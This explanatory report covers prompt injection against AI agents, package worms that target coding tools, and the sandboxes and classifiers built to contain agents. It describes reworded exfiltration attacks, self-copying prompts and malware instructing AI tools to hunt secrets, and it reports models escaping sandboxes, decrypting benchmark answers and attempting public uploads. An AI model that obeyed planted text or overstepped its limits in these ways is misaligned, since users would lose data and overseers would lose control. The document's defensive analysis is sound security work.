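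The researchers then tested several defences against the plainest version of the attack, again with 30 runs each. A standing instruction never to obey web content reduced the leaks from 100% to 67%. Marking the web content as untrusted made no difference on its own, but the two measures together reduced them to 57%. With an allowlist of domains, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every attempt. The attacker's address was deliberately one that no sensible allowlist would include, so the test does not show what happens when an attacker can receive data through a permitted site.

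The results for filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests are harder to interpret. Such a filter acts only after the model has tried to send something, yet recorded attempts fell sharply with these filters on, in one case to zero.

### The same theft in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much the outcome depends on phrasing. Their agent also had to summarise a web page while holding an invented secret, which it was allowed to send to only one trusted address. Its tools were dummies that recorded what the model tried to do. They ran each test with a clean page and with a page containing planted text, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret with the planted text but not with the clean page.

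GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, leaked nothing in 200 trials covering ten kinds of openly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then reworded one of the ten so that handing over the secret looked like a routine part of the job. GPT-4o leaked in 40% of trials across the eight reworded versions, and in every trial of the two strongest. Five of the six models they tested leaked far more after the rewording. The sixth, a small model from Mistral, leaked in about a quarter of trials with the open wording, and its rate hardly changed with the rewording.

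GPT-4o followed the reworded attacks because they looked like part of the task, not because the rewording overcame the rule. It ignored the open attacks because they looked out of place on the page. When the researchers removed the rule, leaks on the reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is less than the difference between two identical runs of the experiment, so the rule had almost no effect.

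When Rahman and Kim gave a smaller OpenAI model only the task of checking whether a page contained a request for a secret, it flagged all 80 planted pages and no clean ones, though they had told it what to look for. A very broad rule against revealing the secret also reduced leaks to zero in 120 trials, but with a narrower version that named specific behaviours, the leak rate was still 49%. Developers who write such a rule therefore have to anticipate what attackers will ask for, or make the rule so broad that its success depends on how widely the model applies it.

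SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, did no better in this test. It stopped a standard attack in all 20 trials, but on the reworded attacks the trained model leaked in 32.5% of trials and the model without this training in 21.2%, a difference too small to mean much. Rahman and Kim note that SecAlign's developers had not trained it for agents with tools. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret also failed when the model disguised it in a way the filter's designers had not foreseen.

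Thirteen new approaches that the researchers wrote from scratch all failed, in 130 trials, so these results don't mean that attackers can write a working attack at will. The successful attacks also didn't work on the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, even though the GPT-4o model leaked through OpenAI's API. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether the product used a different model, a filter, stricter instructions or some combination. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%.

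### How far model-level defences have come

GPT-4o is old, and providers have since worked hard to train models to resist planted text. They report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that succeed. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan is about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure.

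Which of these figures matters depends on the attacker. Someone who plants text in one web page and hopes an agent reads it gets roughly one attempt at each agent. Someone who can keep e-mailing the same assistant, or test attacks privately on the same model first, is closer to having 100 attempts.

Earlier models did much worse. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for two of them, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the newer Opus 5. The tests differ, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

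| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 5% to 6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | Not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

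The risk of a successful attack can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface more than half of the attacks eventually succeeded, even with Anthropic's safeguards on.

Greater capability does not guarantee resistance either. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that browser attacks on models with extended thinking on and no safeguards succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 3.70% against Opus 5, and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with extended thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

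Safeguards outside the model also help. In an earlier browser test that allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, Anthropic's improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. With safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, did about as well or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, though Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

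Most of these figures come from the company that sells the model. An outside competition, which Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several of the model providers, produced a less reassuring result. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and that every model failed at least once. Gray Swan published the results in March, before Opus 5 existed.

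Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims a complete defence against prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and has since added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT for users at higher risk. Anthropic wrote that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective".

### Auto mode and its evaluation

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two checks around the model. The first scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the model reads them. The second, a classifier, reviews each tool call before it runs and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude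 Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. It also gives the classifier information about where an upload would go, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. This helps even when there is no attacker. In one session at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

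To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and testers who had already seen more requests refused less often. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode in this study. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%) and missed 110. People working on their own code might take more care than testers in an artificial project, but they would have to be several times more careful to match auto mode. The study covered dangerous commands in general and does not show how well either would do against an attacker who disguises the danger.

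Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of this gap may come from differences between the users and their tasks.

The best evidence on attacks built to get past the classifier comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve auto mode. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

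Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test complete agents. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and in every scenario planted text was meant to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with its comparable automatic review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. OpenAI had released a new version of that review by the time Anthropic published the results.

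The test is weaker evidence for auto mode than the headline result suggests. With no checks, the Claude models let through an average of only 0.09% of attacks, or about two in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop and the low rate is mostly due to the models. Apollo's 7% is a better measure of the classifier. Multiplying the two rates would understate how many attacks can get past both, because planted text subtle enough to mislead the model is also more likely to lead to an action that looks harmless to the classifier.

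### What zero in 720 rules out

A test with no successes does not prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. For 720 attempts the limit is 0.42%, or about one attack in 240. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts.)

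The attempts are probably not independent, since the testers ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each. If a given scenario either always works against a given model or never does, repeating it adds no information, and the test amounts to only 72 attempts. The limit then rises tenfold to 4.1%, or about one attack in 25.

The true number is somewhere between these cases, and other tests suggest it is closer to 72. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack and ran each ten times on GPT-4o. The versions' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so wording mattered far more than chance, and running one version ten times gave little more information than running it once. The Opus 4.5 figures also suggest that repeated attempts are not independent. If the 100 attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, more than 99% of attacks would eventually have succeeded. The actual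 figure was 63%, presumably because attacks on some targets failed however often they were repeated.

The difference is large against a persistent thief. If the thief has 100 different attacks that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 34% at a success rate of 0.42% and 98% at 4.1%. These success rates are the worst cases that the test could not rule out, and the real rates may be far lower. Testing more scenarios would have narrowed the range much faster than repeating the same ones more times.

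Both limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not prepare for them, but it had tuned them against the older Opus 4.7. It did not let an attacker study the newer models in auto mode and adjust the attacks.

Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page he controlled to make Opus 5 in auto mode run his code in 10 of 15 attempts. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three, three and four successes in sets of five, and repeats Rehberger's warning that the samples are small. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above either limit from the commissioned test, so Rehberger had found a kind of attack that the test's scenarios did not represent.

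According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the software was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, not as a security guarantee. This fits Anthropic's published advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, but it fits less well with the enthusiasm around the launch, when one of the company's engineers joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

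Auto mode also judges actions partly by what the user asked for, so it has little evidence of an attack when the attacker tricks the user into pasting in the harmful request. In an internal Anthropic exercise that used this trick, Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions presented the package as an ordinary part of running the tests. The install command would look like thousands of legitimate ones, and the package's code would steal the data after auto mode's classifier had approved the command.

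## Package worms and the coding agents that install software

Most programs contain a lot of code that their developers did not write. Developers download it as packages from public registries, and those packages usually depend on other packages, so a single business application can include hundreds that nobody chose individually. npm, the largest registry for the programming language JavaScript, belongs to the code-hosting company GitHub.

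Until July 2026, npm's install command ran any setup scripts that came with a package. Some popular packages need these scripts, for example to build part of the package for the user's type of computer. But a script has the same permissions as the person who started the installation, so a malicious one can read that person's files before anyone uses the package.

Developers who publish packages often keep tokens on their machines. A token is a long password that lets software sign in to a service such as npm. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains how a worm's malicious code runs during an installation, searches the machine for tokens, and uses them to spread to other packages. Other publishers install those packages and pass the worm on.

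This cycle can run without an AI agent, since a person or an automated build (a process that assembles and tests a program on a server) can also run the install command. Agents add more installations that nobody watches. If a test fails because a package is missing, a coding agent may install it, and a malicious router can change the command to fetch a different package. Agents can also upload malicious packages, as Claude Mythos 5 did during a security test.

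### Worms made of text

A package worm is a program that runs the same way whether a person or an agent installs it. A self-copying prompt is text that makes a model repeat the text in its output, where another agent may read it and do the same. The prompt can spread without anyone installing it, but only if each model follows the instructions and copies them well enough for the next model to follow.

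Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such a prompt in 2024 and called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They built e-mail assistants that drew on stored messages to write replies. Once an assistant had stored an e-mail containing the prompt, the model could include the prompt in a reply along with private data from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply and could repeat the process.

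The researchers ran the experiment on their own system, with models from Google and OpenAI among others. It showed that a prompt can copy itself between assistants, but it is weak evidence of how far such a prompt would spread among real users, whose assistants differ in what they store and may wait for approval before sending a message.

There appears to be no well-documented case since then of a self-copying prompt spreading outside a laboratory. One likely reason is that attackers find ordinary code more reliable. A model may refuse or misunderstand an instruction, as happened to the attackers who tried to use AI tools in the Nx theft.

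### Nx and the malware that asked AI tools for help

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows to steal Nx's publishing token, then uploaded malicious versions of several packages. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, that these versions were active for four hours.

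The malicious packages' install script collected sensitive data and uploaded it to a public GitHub repository. It also looked for AI tools on the machine, including Claude Code and Gemini, and told them to search for more files worth stealing. The malware was already running with the developer's permissions, so it did not need an agent to gain access to the machine.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis of the leaked data by the security company Wiz, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. Researchers verified over 2,000 of these secrets. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Some of these repositories contained more passwords and keys.

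The theft would have been nearly as bad without the AI tools. About half of the victims had at least one installed, and the tools often had no credit or were not set up properly. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default limit on which folders it could read blocked almost a quarter of the attempts to use it. Many other searches covered only the folder containing Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI search succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases, and Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files the searches produced.

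According to these two accounts, the Nx malware stole npm tokens but did not automatically use them to publish copies of itself, so it was also not a worm.

npm ended the attack by removing the packages and revoking Nx's tokens. The Nx team had noticed that the malicious versions lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, but npm installed packages without that record anyway. GitHub took down the repositories of stolen secrets, which did not cancel the tokens inside them. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later, and the share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked them in bulk.

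Strumpflohner calls it a critical mistake that anyone who gained access to the project's repository could also publish to npm. Nx now requires a person to approve each release.

### Shai-Hulud

Less than three weeks after the Nx theft, GitHub learned of a worm that did publish itself, which researchers named Shai-Hulud. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

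The worm searched for GitHub tokens and for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud keys. It sent them to an address the attacker controlled and also posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then signed in to npm as the victim, added its code to other packages and published new versions of them. CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately and to use only package versions from before 16 September.

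According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company removed the infected packages and made npm reject uploads that contained known traces of the malware. This stopped the worm from spreading because it had to go through npm to reach each new victim. GitHub thought the worm could otherwise have caused an endless stream of attacks, since it stole many kinds of secrets besides npm tokens.

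A second version appeared in November. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that it ran before a package was installed rather than after, which greatly increased the number of machines it could reach. GitHub says this version also stole a wider range of secrets, let the attacker control infected machines remotely, and could destroy data. Allam reports in *How we got hit by Shai-Hulud* that it affected more than 25,000 repositories.

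Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* gives a timeline for one victim, Postman, which makes software for testing connections between programs. On the afternoon of 23 November, the worm infected packages from another project that Postman used. Five hours later, an automated build at Postman installed the new, infected versions because it had no suitable lockfile, a file that fixes the exact version of every package.

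The build had access to a token that could publish many of Postman's packages. Within fifteen minutes the worm had published three infected versions of each of 17 packages. Staff noticed the unusual activity about three hours later and revoked the token within half an hour. They could remove only 13 of the packages themselves, because other public packages depended on the remaining four and npm's rules didn't allow them to withdraw those.

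Postman's timeline suggests that the last infected packages to be removed were available for almost eleven hours, though the company says about six. The build began at 21:00, and npm removed the remaining versions just before 08:00 the next day.

An automated build installed the worm at Postman, and an engineer unknowingly installed it at Trigger.dev, Allam's company. The attacker used credentials from the engineer's machine to explore Trigger.dev's GitHub account and copy its code. None of this required an agent, but if an agent had run the same install command on either machine, the worm would have found the same tokens.

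### From one stolen token to GitHub's own code

The next large campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, began on 29 April 2026. In May it reached TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the attackers compromised 42 packages.

One infected machine belonged to a developer at Nx. The attackers then released a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). A GitHub employee had the add-on installed, and GitHub confirmed that this led to a breach of its internal repositories, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). GitHub put the number of repositories taken at about 3,800, according to Kurmi's *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (2026). The chain of attacks that led to the breach had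 passed through npm, from which GitHub removes worms.

The TanStack compromise also affected OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the intruders got into its GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

### Worms in agents' configuration folders

Coding agents and editors read settings from files in the project folder. Some settings name a command to run automatically when a session starts, which a team might use to set up everyone's machine the same way. In 2026 attackers began planting their own commands in these files.

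Hive Security, a security blog, describes a wave of infections on 19 May that hit 323 packages, including some from a family called AntV. The planted files targeted both Claude Code and VS Code. Such a file makes the agent's software run a command without the model choosing it, so training the model to resist prompt injection makes no difference. A classifier that reviews only the model's tool calls would also miss the command.

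The same technique appeared ten days later at the software company Red Hat, in an attack using malware called Miasma. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says a malicious VS Code add-on gave the attacker access to a GitHub account. The attacker used the account to put malicious code into 32 packages and to alter configuration files to infect the computers of other developers who opened the folders. According to Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, the malware searched for publishing tokens, cloud credentials and the private keys developers use to log in to other machines.

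Red Hat removed the packages, revoked the stolen tokens and isolated the affected computers. It found no infected package in any product. The packages were parts of a website that Red Hat runs for its customers. Red Hat released no new version of the site during the attack, and its release process strips out install scripts anyway.

On 3 June, the Miasma worm spread through both npm and GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* counts 57 malicious npm packages, which started their code in a way that some scanners did not check. The attacker also disguised the malware as a routine update, added it directly to five GitHub repositories, and set it to start through five developer tools, including Claude Code.

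Days later GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the worm had used credentials stolen earlier to plant malware aimed at coding agents. Disabling a repository prevents further downloads but doesn't protect developers who have already downloaded a copy. Red Hat describes Miasma as an open-source kit, so more than one group may be behind these attacks.

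Agents played a larger part here than in Shai-Hulud, since opening a project in Claude Code could start the malware. But they were not essential, because the files in the May wave also worked through VS Code, an ordinary editor, and the credentials used to access Microsoft's repositories had been stolen beforehand.

A worm called ChainDrop followed in August. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) says that ChainDrop infected 444 packages that together had about two billion downloads a month, and that opening a project in VS Code could be enough to start it. There were probably far fewer victims than the download figure suggests, because many downloads are of older, clean versions. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) was describing such worms as ordinary.

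An agent can also run malicious code through its own actions. In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, showed that a repository that looked clean could lead a coding agent to run hostile code. The demonstration did not involve a worm, but it means developers cannot rely on inspecting a project before they give it to an agent.

### Conditions for spread and the controls that remove them

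GitHub says that no single security measure can stop these attacks, because they combine several weaknesses. The worms relied on four conditions in particular.

| Condition | Control |
|---|---|
| Code runs automatically | Turn off install scripts, and review any commands in a project's settings before opening it in an agent or editor |
| The code can reach credentials | Work in a sandbox that contains no valuable tokens, and use tokens that expire soon |
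| Those credentials can publish packages | Require a person to approve each release |
| Other people's machines accept new releases at once | Use a lockfile, and wait before installing new versions |

npm was slow to remove the first condition. blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any* dates npm 12, which turned off the install scripts of other people's packages by default, to 8 July 2026. A rival installer for the same packages, pnpm, had done this eighteen months earlier. As GitHub (2026) explained before the release, developers can still allow the scripts they need.

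The change protects only people who have installed the new version, and it does not cover commands in a project's settings. Malicious code can also run later, when a program first uses the package. A person might not run that program until days after the installation, by which time someone may have reported the malicious code. An agent repairing a failing test will probably rerun the tests within minutes, so the delay protects it much less.

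Short-lived tokens also give limited protection against a worm that acts quickly. After the first Shai-Hulud attack, GitHub planned to limit publishing tokens to seven days, but the worm at Postman needed only fifteen minutes. Expiry is more useful against thieves who keep tokens for later. GitHub says that saved tokens can lead to a new campaign weeks or months after the first. When Wiz published its analysis of the Nx theft, more than 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid.

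Many projects have instead adopted trusted publishing, in which npm accepts packages from an approved automated workflow, so there is no long-lasting token to steal. Nx, Postman and PostHog, another company hit in November, moved to it after their attacks. However, the attacker behind Red Hat's malicious packages got into the approved workflow and published them through it, so a package published this way can be malicious even if it has a valid signature.

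The system can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one from research by the company Bloom Security. The exposed packages had ten million downloads, though this does not mean that anyone attacked them.

Human approval addresses this weakness more directly. In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second proof of identity. A worm that controls only the automated workflow cannot provide that proof. The approver still has to notice that something is wrong, but an unexpected request to release 51 new versions would be hard to miss. Staged publishing is optional, so it protects only the projects that adopt it.

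### How much a short wait helps

Waiting before installing new releases would have prevented many of these infections. The packages that infected Postman had been compromised for only five hours. The malicious Nx versions lasted four hours, and PostHog's lasted just over five, according to ilert, which makes incident management software. A one-day wait would have been long enough in all three cases.

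The wait before installing new versions might not have been long enough at Red Hat, where the attacker got in on 29 May and the company disclosed the compromise on 1 June. Since April, pnpm has by default refused to install versions less than a day old. npm has a similar setting, but users have to turn it on. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days, except for updates that fix security flaws.

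Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits to install new releases, although some discoveries depend on someone installing the package. The malicious LiteLLM packages came to light because they crashed a computer that had installed them. But the Nx team recognised its malicious versions by their missing provenance, and Postman's staff noticed strange publishing activity. Scanners can also examine a package during the wait without running it on a developer's machine.

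These controls can stop a worm even if only some people use them. A worm keeps growing only if each infected publisher leads to more than one other infected publisher on average. Suppose 1,000 machines install a publisher's infected packages before npm removes them, and one machine in 200 holds a token the worm can use. Each infected publisher then leads to five more. If waiting periods cut the number of installations by 60%, that number falls to two, and the worm still grows. If 60% of publishers also require human approval for releases, it falls to 0.8, and the worm dies out.

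The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any worm that needs all four conditions. It applies only to how the worm spreads. In the example, 400 machines would still install each publisher's infected packages and could lose their secrets, even if the worm reached no one else.

### Keeping tokens away from the agent

Keeping tokens out of the agent's sandbox is probably the most useful of these measures for a company that uses coding agents. An agent that is fixing a test rarely needs permission to publish a package. GitHub already recommends a sandbox for all development work.

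An allowlist of network addresses is a weaker defence against these worms than against much other data-stealing malware. CISA advised organisations to block the address to which Shai-Hulud sent secrets, but the worm also posted secrets on GitHub and spread through npm, and many developers need both sites for their work. If there is no token on the machine, the malware cannot use the developer's accounts on either site, but it can still send source code out of the sandbox through a permitted address.

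## How Anthropic contains Claude and where its sandboxes let data out

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that relies on the developer's operating system. For Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, Anthropic built a virtual machine that runs on the user's computer.

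In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of all three designs, including cases in which data got out or an outsider's commands ran. Willison often complains that sandbox makers document their work too poorly for anyone to know how far to trust it, and he praised Anthropic for doing better. Anthropic sells the products it describes, but it had no reason to invent failures, so the descriptions of those are the most useful part of the account.

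### Why Anthropic stopped relying on approval

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risks. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's records, users approved about 93% of the requests.

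Most of an agent's commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The later study of auto mode is stronger evidence of carelessness, since its testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted Claude more often while it worked. They had stopped checking each step and instead watched for signs that the work was going wrong. Those signs become harder to spot as agents write more complicated commands and as one person supervises several agents at once.

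Anthropic responded by letting Claude run commands without asking, as long as they stayed inside a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), this cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. A developer who used to see 50 requests a day would see eight, and would be more likely to read each one. The figure doesn't measure safety, though, and developers at other companies may need more exceptions.

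Agents' greater access was another reason for the change. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown as people give agents more access. In mid-2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but a year later it routinely gave Claude that much access.

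A sandbox also works whether the user asks for something harmful, an outsider plants instructions, or the model oversteps without any prompting. Anthropic has seen Claude models overstep by escaping a sandbox to finish a task, and by working out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answers. A password kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it in any of these cases.

### The three designs compared

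| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files within reach | Files the user uploads or keeps in a project, and files Claude creates | Commands can read most of the computer, but write only to the project and a temporary folder | Folders the user selects, and Claude's settings folder |
| Credentials | Those on the user's computer are out of reach | Commands can read them unless the developer blocks or masks them | They stay in the computer's password store |
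| Network | Off, limited to a list, or open, depending on the plan and settings | Closed until someone approves a destination | Limited to a list |
| Cost to the user | No lasting workspace, and a limit of 30 MB per file | Some tools fail, and the user has to judge exceptions | The virtual machine has to start, and security software cannot see inside it |

### claude.ai's temporary container

A container gives a program its own files and processes, but the program normally shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel could let the program escape the container. Anthropic uses gVisor, software that handles most of the program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

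Each session starts with fresh files, and the container is deleted afterwards. This nearly meets Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep nothing between calls, and it stops planted instructions from remaining in the container for the next session. Anthropic worries more about products with persistent memory or workspaces, because an agent may reload planted text every time it starts.

Since the code never runs on the user's computer, Anthropic's main concern was to protect its own servers and keep its customers' sessions apart. But the conversation may contain private data, which could leave through the container's network connection. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, individual subscribers' containers can by default reach a list of approved addresses that includes npm, GitHub and Anthropic's API. For new Enterprise customers, the network is off by default.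 Administrators can add addresses to the list or allow almost the whole internet.

Outside services connected through MCP keep working even when the container's network is off. Anthropic's claim that turning off the network "eliminates this risk entirely", meaning the risk that planted text makes Claude send data to an outside server, is therefore too strong. A company that turns the network off still has to check what Claude could send through those connections.

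### Claude Code's operating-system sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to restrict a command and any program it starts. This matters because a command that runs a project's tests may start dozens of programs that neither the user nor the model has examined.

A command inside the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards the command's traffic. The proxy checks the name of each destination against an allowlist, which starts empty. Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs a destination that isn't on the list.

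According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, whereas Codex runs in one by default. The sandbox covers only shell commands, the kind a person could type in a terminal. Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP tools on the computer run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. A command that fails inside the sandbox can also run again outside it if the user, an existing permission rule or auto mode's classifier allows it. Companies can disable both fallbacks.

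By default, sandboxed commands can also read files that contain passwords and keys. Developers can block access to those files or tell Claude Code to mask particular credentials. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value when the command contacts an approved site. The command can sign in to GitHub, for example, without holding the token. Masking stops a malicious command from copying the token, but the command could still use it on the approved site while the session lasts. Developers have to list each credential themselves because Claude Code has no built-in list.

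The sandbox also breaks some ordinary tools. Docker, which developers use to run containers, does not work inside it, and neither do most database clients. A developer can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the developer's full access. If a developer exempts every tool that causes trouble, the sandbox may cover only the commands that least need it.

For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a stand-alone version of the sandbox, so that the limits cover every tool. It also warns that any sandbox with network access can leak what the agent can read.

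### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to understand commands, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the real computer. If a command took full control of the virtual machine, the hypervisor would still limit what it could do.

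The user chooses which folders the virtual machine can access. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, with reading and writing allowed, or with reading and writing but not deleting allowed. These options limit the damage Claude could do to the files, but none stops it from leaking a file it can read. The virtual machine receives a token with limited permissions for each session, and Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's login.

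In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer, leaving only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP tools out, partly because some of them needed to reach other programs on the computer.

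Moving the loop weakened the protection for files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent now reads files and fetches web pages from the computer itself, and permission checks in the Cowork app control what it may access. A mistake in those checks could expose files that were inaccessible from the original virtual machine. Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code, which may be right for the risks from running code.

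Most new Cowork sessions no longer use this design. Anthropic began running sessions on its own servers in July (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks for individual subscribers have run only on those servers since 6 October, and those subscribers cannot switch back. Some business customers can still use the virtual machine.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the cloud version, which has more in common with claude.ai's container. Each session gets a temporary sandbox, and all its traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so code inside the sandbox cannot change the proxy's rules. The tokens it holds expire within hours. Credentials for connected services never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers contact those services for it.

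This change protects the user's computer better and removes some risk of theft, but it gives Anthropic more of the user's data. Claude can reach a folder on the computer only through the desktop app, and it fetches a copy of each file that a task needs. In a local session, a program in the virtual machine could add up the columns of a large spreadsheet and pass only the totals to the model. In the cloud, the whole spreadsheet goes to Anthropic's servers. The change also has smaller drawbacks. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that very large files may be slower, and that working files disappear after the session unless Claude gives them to the user.

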